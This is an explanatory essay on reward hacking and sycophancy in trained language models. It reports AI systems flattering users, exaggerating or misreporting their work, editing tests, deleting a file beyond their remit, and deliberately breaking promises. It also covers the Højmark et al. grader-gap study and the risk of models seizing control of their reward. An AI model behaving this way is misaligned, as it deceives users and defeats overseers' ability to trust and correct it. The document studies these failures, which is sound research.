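Wen and colleagues then repeated the training but rewarded correctness, using the answer key for the questions and the full set of tests for the programs. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than before. The arguments about passages remained unconvincing because the new reward did not favour better arguments, and evaluators often chose "unsure". On programs, evaluators' confidence matched the truth more closely. Since only the reward had changed, the extra persuasiveness must have come from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

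The question-answering result is weaker evidence because the policy may have trained without the passage. The paper lists the policy's training inputs for that task as only the question and the answer options. If the passage was missing, the policy had limited room to become more accurate, and better arguments were the easiest way to a higher reward, though the control run shows that some improvement was still possible. The pattern was the same in the programming task, where the policy saw the whole problem. Still, these were 7-billion-parameter models, small even in 2024, and their evaluators had limited time.

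### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This problem appeared on a much larger scale in 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. The update also added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

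OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI has experienced staff try out each model by hand, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to release it.

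The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, quoted in part by Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

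OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May. It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. It did not report results from training runs that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the thumbs ratings.

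The A/B test failed because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are very similar to the signal that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on such a test whether or not its answers had improved. The staff who sensed a problem were judging the model against OpenAI's written description of how it should behave, which discourages sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good.

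OpenAI also reported that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that the effect was broad. *From Preference Data to Personalization* has since found a broad effect across 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

People's liking for agreement extends beyond one product. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models affirmed users' actions about 49% more often than people did. In experiments, participants rated an agreeable model's answers as better than those of a less agreeable version, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right in a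 personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. The experiments show that training on such ratings would reward agreement, although the comparison with human advice does not show that training on approval made the models so affirming. Because personal conflicts rarely have a clear correct answer, a developer would have trouble telling from the ratings alone whether the advice was good.

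### Apparent success on hard tasks

By 2026, people were giving models whole projects whose results could take a long time to check. In April, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described the consequences in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. In Greenblatt's experience, models often oversell their work, play down problems, or stop early and claim to have finished. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheat without making this clear. Greenblatt uses the term *apparent-success-seeking* for the underlying tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. Greenblatt attributes it more to a collection of habits that scored well in training than to any single aim, and suspects that models mostly aren't actively trying to appear successful.

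Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations. The model often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it, typically those that were harder or more likely to fail. When asked directly whether it has completed the instructions, a model typically admits at once that it has not, so the information missing from the report was available to it.

Having a second AI review the work helps, but not reliably. A model's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the model had achieved something it had not. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated and exaggerated could look better to a reviewer than runs that had achieved more. If a developer used such reviews as a reward, training would favour the exaggeration.

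This account is based mainly on Greenblatt's own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, along with other people's impressions, and contains no systematic counts. Greenblatt acknowledges giving models unusually difficult tasks and letting them run unsupervised for long periods, which probably makes such behaviour more common and more visible. It is often hard to tell whether a model exaggerated or failed to notice that its work was poor. The proposed cause, faulty grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning, is a conjecture. It fits the results of Wen and colleagues, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training.

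Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as Greenblatt's were for Opus. There are signs of progress. Opus 4.6 was already less prone to stop early than Opus 4.5. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI was reporting on its own models, and coding is easier to check than much of the work that concerned Greenblatt.

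### How often do agents cheat?

Cheating is easier to count than exaggeration, and the security company Gray Swan began publishing counts of it in December 2026. Its benchmark, part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

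Cheating rates for the 20 models range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Rates can also differ widely within a company, as with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated in 18.6%. The 0.8% rate suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't make cheating unavoidable. Developers evidently have some control over it, though the rates don't show which of their methods work.

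A low rate on these scenarios doesn't settle Greenblatt's question. Gray Swan can count cheating only on tasks where it can recognise it, and Greenblatt worries most about work where that is difficult. Suppose a developer asks a model to invent a better training method, and the model's write-up reports a large gain. A reviewer could check whether the gain is real by rerunning the experiments and comparing the result with a good human method. If the reviewer reads only the write-up, any exaggeration will go undetected and won't be counted as cheating.

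Asking a model whether it cheated is less reliable than Greenblatt's experience suggests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and used another language model to check the records for cheating. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. AISI treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds because the monitoring model probably missed some cases.

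### How easily can the evaluator check the work?

Training a system on approval leads to accuracy when the evaluator can easily tell good work from bad. Sharma and colleagues found this in both people and reward models. They showed crowdworkers, who had no internet access, a persuasive falsehood and a well-explained correction. Most preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

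A further experiment suggests that an evaluator can choose a sycophantic answer even when a truthful one is available. The researchers drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to agree with the user, and had different evaluators pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal evaluator, which always preferred a truthful answer, picked a sycophantic one only about 25% of the time, when none of the candidates was truthful. So on roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model rejected an available truthful answer in favour of a sycophantic one.

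How hard an answer is to check depends on the evaluator's time and tools as well as on the task. Wen and colleagues took their answer key from people who had read the same passages without a time limit, so the questions were checkable, but not within three minutes by someone reading a persuasive argument. Closer review also seems to catch most misconduct by agents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that combine overreach with deception, but only five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The catalogue can include only cases that somebody discovered.

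A quick, exact check can still reward cheating if it covers only part of what the designers want. Many cybersecurity tests ask an agent to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The string is easy to check, but it doesn't show how the agent got it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 such tasks. On average the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some of the cheating consisted of finding a published solution online. Detailed rules and a threat of automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though such instructions increased it for four models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told teams of coding agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of the agents cheated in the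 first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

The evaluator must also care about accuracy. Wen and colleagues paid people to find the right answer, but those people still failed because the errors were hard to see. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up has no such task and may simply have enjoyed the answer. More time or better tools would help people who are trying to find the right answer, but would do little for users who are rating how much they enjoyed a response, even when the facts are easy to check.

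Greenblatt thinks apparent-success-seeking will very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check. On these tasks, experts often disagree, no program can test the result, and checking the work may be little easier than doing it. Nobody can draw up an answer key for them like the one Wen and colleagues had, so it would be hard even to measure whether a model was becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate.

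## Do trained models aim at the grader's approval?

A coding agent that can't fix a program sometimes edits the tests so that they pass. It may do this out of a habit that grew stronger because it scored well in training, or it may work out what its grader checks and do whatever satisfies it. Reward has shaped the policy in both cases, but a policy can have the habit without representing reward or a grader. Højmark and colleagues call an agent reward-seeking only if it acts on its beliefs about its grader. A reward-seeking agent would stop editing tests if it learned that its grader now penalised this, while an agent acting out of habit could continue.

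A model can be reward-seeking on some tasks and not on others. For example, if its coding tasks in training had visible tests, it might reason about graders when it writes code but rely on habits in ordinary conversation.

### Why good behaviour doesn't answer the question

When a grader checks dates against an encyclopedia, a model that follows its developers' intent and a model that follows the grader will both say that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. They earn the same reward, so training on questions like this does not favour either model, however many questions are used. If both models came to believe that the encyclopedia wrongly gave the date as 1987, the first would still answer 1989, but the second would answer 1987.

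When the grader and the developers disagree about a training task, training favours a policy that follows the grader. Suppose they agree on 980 of 1,000 tasks. A policy that predicts the grader perfectly and a policy that follows the developers both earn full reward on the 980, so training favours neither on those tasks. On the other 20, only the first policy earns full reward.

Developers can often correct a model that has learned the wrong cue by varying the training tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run right. Moving the coin would expose that mistake. Nothing similar works for reward-seeking, because a policy that correctly follows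 the grader will follow the reward wherever developers move it.

### A habit or a goal?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner made what is probably the best-known case against assuming that trained systems pursue reward. In common reinforcement-learning methods, the algorithm uses reward to adjust the policy, strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. It strengthens computations about reward only if the robot already had them and they helped produce the action. Training that selects for high reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it, such as a clean floor. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, yet most people want many other things more.

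Turner has since withdrawn part of this argument. Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still doubts that ordinary training will produce a system that reliably prefers reward itself to a completed task. Even if Turner is right, models could still hack rewards often, since a model can write the expected test results into a program without any interest in the reward signal.

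Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, argues the opposite. Cotra imagines developers using human feedback to train one powerful model on tasks as different as software development, novel-writing and games. Human raters make mistakes on all of them. A model that is always honest loses some reward whenever a rater would have preferred something else, whereas a model that works out what will score best does not. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game", and argues that training selects for it, but leaves open whether the model values reward for its own sake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith supports this argument in a 2023 report, on which Højmark and colleagues draw. He argues that understanding the grader helps a model score well in almost every environment, whereas editing tests helps only where there are tests to edit.

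These positions conflict less than they seem to. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the principle that a motivation gains influence in training if it causes behaviour that gets that motivation selected. Wanting reward meets this condition, but so do wanting something else in the long run and scoring well to get it, and having a patchwork of habits that together produce a high score. In the example with 1,000 tasks, a model that had learned a separate trick for each of the 20 disputed tasks would also earn full reward. Selection doesn't favour any one of several motivations that score equally well, so the result also depends on which of them a pretrained model acquires most easily.

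A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this account leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. It also stresses that AIs with different motives can behave nearly identically in training but produce radically different outcomes in deployment. Theory therefore allows several answers, and experiments are needed to find out which one is right for a particular model.

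### What models write about their graders

Some models mention their graders in the reasoning they write before answering. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of data after the request showed that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In another case, a model added irrelevant text processing to its code because a grading script in its workspace checked for it.

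The researchers picked these transcripts for their clarity, but such reasoning was common. On evaluations designed to bring it out, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have come without written reasoning about a grader. Written reasoning can also make a model seem more focused on the grader than it is, since a model that writes about getting a high score may simply mean doing the task well.

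### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt may not change that belief, because capable models tend to suspect a trick. One model given such a prompt chose the users' preference because it reasoned that the real graders would reward that choice. Another took the stated grader preference for a trap. Both answers seemed to put someone else's preference ahead of the grader's, but the first model had chosen its answer to win approval.

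The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model with *synthetic document fine-tuning*. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that treated it as an established fact. The researchers then trained the model under study on these documents in the same way as in pretraining. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on that knowledge, because the model might have copied such an example.

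Teaching a model a single belief about what the grader rewards turned out not to be enough to show whether it aims at the grader's approval. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and began to use comprehensions. Similarly, a model that served its users faithfully might assume that they liked whatever the grader rewarded.

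The final method makes the grader's preferences conflict with the users'. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks.

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − rate when the grader rewards loops

The gap is zero if a model gives both authorities equal weight, positive if the grader has more influence, and negative if the users do. The study also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against the fictional EU law. It tested two more matters of style, quotation marks and error handling, and averaged over all three using log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% cannot move much further.

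To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the authority each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned very slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model had. Training had moved it towards users on all four sets, so the method seems more reliable at detecting a change in a model than at ranking the authorities that influence it.

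### Style, promises and reward hacking

The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whether the grader was paired with users, the leadership or EU law. Allowing for sampling noise, they put the probability of a rise at over 99.9% in each case. Pairings without the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. Among these, the gap between users and EU law also rose, with 98% probability, but only slightly.

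A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model needed a file-editing tool to complete a programming task, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these roles. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

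| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under one belief as under the other, and at the late checkpoint they were about 68 times as high. In one transcript, the late model noted that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests. It made the promise, planned to break it, and called this explicit deception. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

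The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion does little to explain the 87%. Nearly all the difference between 87% and 9% came from the other copy, which became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The simplest explanation is that the late checkpoint already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted. The 9% is not reassuring, because the leadership in that condition wanted the task finished, so the model mostly acted against its developers' stated wishes in both conditions.

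At the early checkpoint, training on either set of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. Comparing the two copies largely removes that effect, since both were trained on text about honesty.

For a further test, Redwood Research supplied two open models it had trained on programming tasks with unit tests as the only source of reward. Both had learned to tamper with the unit tests. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood had already noticed stronger reward hacking in gpt-oss-120b.

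Habit alone does not easily explain this result. A habit of editing test files would not lead a model to replace loops with comprehensions because a grader likes them, and the documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned. But the figures come from one feature of style on one set of short tasks. The other two features showed the same trend on those tasks, while on the promise task the Kimi reward hacker's gaps were often smaller than the original model's, or negative.

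### How much do these results establish?

The most obvious alternative explanation for the trend in o3 is that later checkpoints made better use of the documents. They did mention the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, although every checkpoint could recall the claims when asked directly. When the researchers kept only transcripts in which the model recalled the claims correctly, the average gap still grew. However, on the ten sets of tasks the researchers had added to their original four, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's transcripts.

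The artificial preferences raise another problem, because it is believable that a grader checks quotation marks but not that executives treat double quotes as a core value. A model that doubted the documents about executives would appear to favour the grader. Such doubts could widen the gap between the grader and the other authorities at any checkpoint, but they could explain the gap's growth only if doubts about the other authorities grew more than doubts about the grader. When asked how realistic the documents were, a late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings than an early one for all the authorities. Højmark and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since what a model says about a document may differ from what it absorbs in training. They suggest, but did not run, a test that sets the grader against Python's official style guide. If the model still favoured the grader, the grader's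 close association with code could not be the only reason for its influence.

The trend also varied by task. On short Python tasks and the promise task, the grader gap clearly grew against every opponent. On programming tasks involving an ethical dilemma, the probability that it had grown against users was 17%. On a set of ordinary programming exercises, the probabilities of growth ranged from 60% to 81%. All the o3 evidence comes from one training run, and each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. The researchers repeated one setting five times with a smaller model and got rates between 82% and 86%, which suggests that chance differences between copies are small. But any two of the five document collections shared more than 80% of their contents, so the test probably understates those differences.

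The checkpoints had no safety training, so their 87% can't be used to estimate how often the released o3 breaks promises. Safety training might teach a model to give the developers' wishes more weight. But it doesn't seem to remove the leaning towards the grader, since the original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released after safety training, still showed a 33-point gap. That gap concerns coding style, though, where a safety-trained model has little reason to resist a grader. Nobody has reported running the promise experiment on a released model.

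Another objection is that fine-tuning produces a new model, while the conclusions are about the original. Højmark and colleagues reply that their documents contain no demonstrations of behaviour and that the method recovered most of the preferences they had planted. They did not compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad range of unrelated tasks, the best way to look for side effects.

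Other critics argue from everyday use. Some people who use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol daily for software work report that it hardly ever cheats. By contrast, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested it before its release in 2026 and recorded the highest cheating rate it had seen from any public model on the set-up it used. In that test, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The users argue that a model that looked for a grader in every conversation would be nearly useless. They also think many annoying behaviours look like fixed habits. For example, models keep up mannerisms that AI judges presumably rewarded in training, even after a user objects to them. The users argue that a system flexibly pursuing approval would drop these mannerisms.

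Defenders of the reward-seeking account answer that other users, including Greenblatt, do see cheating outside tests, and that the document experiments show models adapting to what they believe about a grader. Both sides could be right. A model could adapt flexibly to win the grader's approval on tasks that resemble its graded training tasks and fall back on habits elsewhere. This mixture fits the uneven results across tasks and is one of the outcomes Mallen and Shlegeris allow for. If a model does behave this way, its record in ordinary use would be little help in predicting its behaviour on a task that looks graded.

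### Approval as an end or as a means

A reward-seeking model may want approval for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) or as a means to something else (instrumental reward-seeking), such as avoiding modification by its developers or gaining influence later. The document experiments can't distinguish these motives, because they change what the grader rewards, and a model with either motive would change its behaviour in response.

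To distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, researchers would need to change a different belief, about whether the grader's verdict has consequences. They could give the model documents stating that scores no longer affect how developers retrain or deploy it. The first model would still try to please the grader, while the second would no longer have a reason to. Højmark and colleagues did not try this.

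The difference matters because a model with a further goal has a reason to behave well only while its overseers can affect that goal. Carlsmith considers such models more dangerous. Terminal reward-seeking is also risky, because it gives a model no guidance when no grader is present, and in the extreme case the model might try to take control of the process that assigns its reward.

### Consequences for alignment tests

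If a model's honesty depends on its beliefs about grading, the result of an honesty test depends on what the model infers from the test about its grader. The late o3 checkpoint could look fairly trustworthy or thoroughly untrustworthy on the same task. Honesty tests are often recognisable, and a reward-seeking model that recognises one will probably infer that honesty scores well. Its good result would then look the same as the result of a model that is honest for other reasons. The low cheating rates that Gray Swan found in some recent models could likewise reflect either reward-seeking or honesty for other reasons.

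Training against bad results may not solve the problem. A model penalised for failing an honesty test might become more honest, or it might learn only that graders reward honesty in such situations. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study, which several of them worked on, as some support for this worry. In that study, training against covert misbehaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. A partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the developers want the behaviour the grader rewards. The model then no longer earns reward for knowingly ignoring their wishes, though the training can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

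Højmark and colleagues recommend measuring reward-seeking throughout training, not only before release. A sudden rise in the grader gap might be a sign that developers are rewarding something the model recognises as unintended. A gap near zero would be harder to interpret, because on an unfamiliar model it could mean either that the grader has no special influence or that the model never acted on the documents. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, and even then models often failed to recall the new beliefs during complex tasks.

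## When is learned behaviour stable but wrong?

Suppose a learner has to estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, but its only source of information is an instrument that always reads 12. If the estimate starts at 10 and each update covers half the remaining distance to the reading, it moves to 11, 11.5, 11.75 and so on, and settles at 12. The updates and the training error both shrink towards zero, but the estimate ends up off by 2. More data would not help, because every reading would still be 12.

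Suppose a different instrument reads 8 half the time and 12 the other half. A learner that minimises squared error on these readings settles at 10, which is correct. But every reading differs from its estimate by 2, so its average squared error never falls below 4. Anyone who compared only the two learners' training errors would pick the other learner, whose estimate is wrong.

Behaviour can be stable in at least three ways:

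- Training has settled. The loss (the error that training minimises) is flat and updates are small.
- Outputs repeat. The model gives the same answer on every run.
- Retraining returns the same model, which makes the model a fixed point of retraining.

A model can have one kind of stability without the others. A model whose training has settled may still answer differently from run to run, because it gives several answers a substantial probability. A model that always answers a question the same way may still change when developers retrain it on data that its own use has altered. None of the three kinds implies that the model is correct, because each is a comparison of the model only with itself or with its training signal.

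### When training settles on a biased signal

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, study the general form of the first example. They call a learner stable but wrong if optimisation continues normally or settles while what it has learned stays systematically away from an independently defined objective. Their proof adds a constant error, b, to every update:

new estimate = old estimate − step size × (slope of the true loss + b)

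If the true loss is bowl-shaped and the steps are small enough, the estimate settles where the slope equals −b. The slope is zero at the correct answer, so the learner settles somewhere else unless b is also zero. In the example, the slope is the estimate minus 10 and b is −2, so the estimate settles at 12 instead of 10. The loss of a real neural network is not bowl-shaped, so the proof shows only that stable but wrong states can exist.

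The experiments covered a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers trained each system normally, then introduced a bias and kept measuring performance against the true objective.

| System | Biased signal | During biased training | True performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | One point off every reward | Updates continued without breakdown | Return fell 30–42% |
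| Robot | Half of the action assessments reversed at random | Updates continued without breakdown | Return fell 53–84% |
| Image classifier | Small bright patch on every training image of a car | Loss fell | Accuracy on cars without the patch fell from about 90% to 58–62% after 20 or more passes through the data |
| Image classifier | Half of the car labels changed to suit the model's own predictions | Loss rose briefly, then fell | Accuracy on cars ended at 23–50% |
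| Language model | Answers to percentage and fraction problems multiplied by 1.25 | Loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007 | Accuracy on these problems fell from 67% to 6% |
| Language model | The same false answers, with the model's own answers helping to decide where they appeared | Loss fell from 0.246 to 0.022 | Accuracy on these problems fell from 67% to 13% |

The language model learned the false answers it was taught, while its accuracy on other problems fell only from 77% to about 70%. A developer who looked only at the loss would have concluded that training had succeeded.

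The patch experiment is more worrying because every label was correct, yet the classifier came to rely on the patch, which appeared only on cars. Validation does not protect against this kind of error when the held-out data share the bias. In a demonstration with real chest X-rays, researchers selected images so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from the front and every healthy patient from the back. The model scored 97.9% on validation images with the same pattern, but only 39.6% on test images that reversed it.

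Random errors did much less damage than systematic ones. When the researchers changed half of the car labels at random, the classifier still recognised 92–94% of cars. Random changes spread over the nine other classes would give each wrong label only about 6% of the car images, so "car" would remain by far the most common label. The changes based on the model's predictions were just as frequent, but they put the errors where the model already tended to make them. But feedback from a model's own predictions isn't always harmful. In another test, after every pass, the classifier relabelled the images it had classified with the least confidence. It eventually relabelled about 70% of the training set, yet accuracy on cars stayed above 90%.

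The robot experiments are the weakest evidence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that the policy kept updating without numerical breakdown, not that it had settled. In the second robot experiment, the training algorithm estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, and the researchers reversed that estimate with probability p. On average, this leaves 1 − 2p of the original signal. At p = 0.3, 40% remains, still in the right direction, and performance showed no consistent decline. At p = 0.5, the average signal is zero, so those runs show what happens when a policy follows noise, not when it learns a consistent falsehood. At p = 0.7, the average signal points in the wrong direction, and returns eventually fell by 98%.

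Deducting one point from every reward does harm even though it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The likely reason is that the robot collects a reward at every moment until it falls over, so the deductions make staying upright less valuable.

### Correcting an established error

Zhang and colleagues also tested what it takes to change a wrong conclusion. They simulated an automated laboratory that searches a five-dimensional space of possible experiments for the best result. A broad region, A, gives good results and is easy to find. A narrow, remote region, B, gives slightly better ones, with a true average of about 0.73 compared with 0.67 for A. After 332 observations, the model ranked A above B in 19 of 20 runs. They excluded the other run, in which the search had found a third region better than A. They then gave the model a few extra observations and refitted it.

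| Extra observations | Runs corrected with random locations | Runs corrected with locations near B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

The random observations were accurate but almost never relevant. A region that spans a fifth of the range in each of five dimensions fills only about 1/3,000 of the space, so ten random points would almost certainly miss it. In a matched simulation where A really was better, none of the extra observations led the model to prefer B, so targeted evidence did not simply push the model towards whichever region it described.

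The result was less clear-cut for the image classifier, where general evidence helped somewhat but targeted evidence helped much more. Adding the patch to pictures of other things changed the classifier's prediction 33.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% before the biased training. The researchers then trained it further with 50 added examples, about half of them patched images of other things with correct labels. This reduced the rate to about 10% and raised accuracy on cars from 48% to 81%. Training on the same images without the patch reduced the rate by only 9 percentage points, compared with 23 with the patch.

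These experiments show that a system can have a serious error even while its loss is falling, and that a small amount of well-chosen evidence can sometimes correct it. They don't show how often deployed systems have such errors, because the researchers built every bias themselves. The corrections also required someone to know what was wrong, either that B was worth comparing with A or that the patch meant nothing. The researchers don't claim to have a method for finding unknown errors.

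### Beliefs that never meet the evidence against them

Unlike the instrument that always reads 12, the simulated laboratory made observations that were noisy but not biased. It went wrong because it searched mostly in places that its model rated as promising, and so never collected the observations that would have changed its ranking.

In 1993, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called this kind of situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player in a game does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and everything they observe agrees with those beliefs. Their beliefs about situations that never arise can still be false. A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, is stricter because each player's strategy must be a best response to what the others would actually do.

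A commuter can be in much the same position without any opponents. Suppose the commuter takes a 40-minute train because they believe the bus takes an hour, when it actually takes 30 minutes. Every journey confirms what they believe about the train. Because they believe the bus is slower, they have no reason to try it, so they never test that belief.

Training on approval could produce something similar. A policy might come to agree with every user who gets a date wrong, even though raters would prefer a well-explained correction. Because the policy never offers a correction, raters never get to score one. More ratings of the same policy would not reveal their preference, but asking them to judge a few corrections written by someone else would. This remedy would fail if the raters themselves preferred agreement.

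Zhang and colleagues do not use Fudenberg and Levine's term, and their laboratory is only an approximate example of it. The laboratory's search procedure gives some value to exploring uncertain places, and they stopped the search after 30 rounds, so a longer one might have found B without help.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also prevent evidence against itself from appearing by changing the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that considers a loan applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. They call such predictions performative and distinguish two properties that a model can have:

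- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that its own use produces.
- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model's use produces. Retraining on those data would return the same model.

Testing whether a model is stable only requires checking whether another model would fit the existing data better, while testing whether it is optimal requires imagining how the world would respond to a replacement.

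Suppose the bank's forecast affects the chance of default in this way:

chance of default = 0.3 + 0.5 × forecast

The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is chance × (1 − chance) + (chance − forecast)², where chance is the probability of default. Here this simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1 × forecast. If the bank retrains, its next forecast is the default rate it has just observed.

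| Forecast | Resulting chance of default | Expected loss | Next forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Only a forecast of 0.6 is stable. Each round of retraining halves the forecast's distance from 0.6, wherever the bank starts. A forecast of 1 has the lowest expected loss, but the bank would not keep it after retraining, because only 80% of borrowers would then default.

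The stable forecast is correct, since 60% of borrowers do default when the bank forecasts 0.6. The optimal forecast is 20 percentage points too high, but it has a lower loss because it makes defaults more common and therefore easier to predict. If the designers actually want few defaults, the best forecast in the table is 0, which has the highest loss. A stable model therefore need not minimise its loss, and neither stability nor minimal loss guarantees a good outcome.

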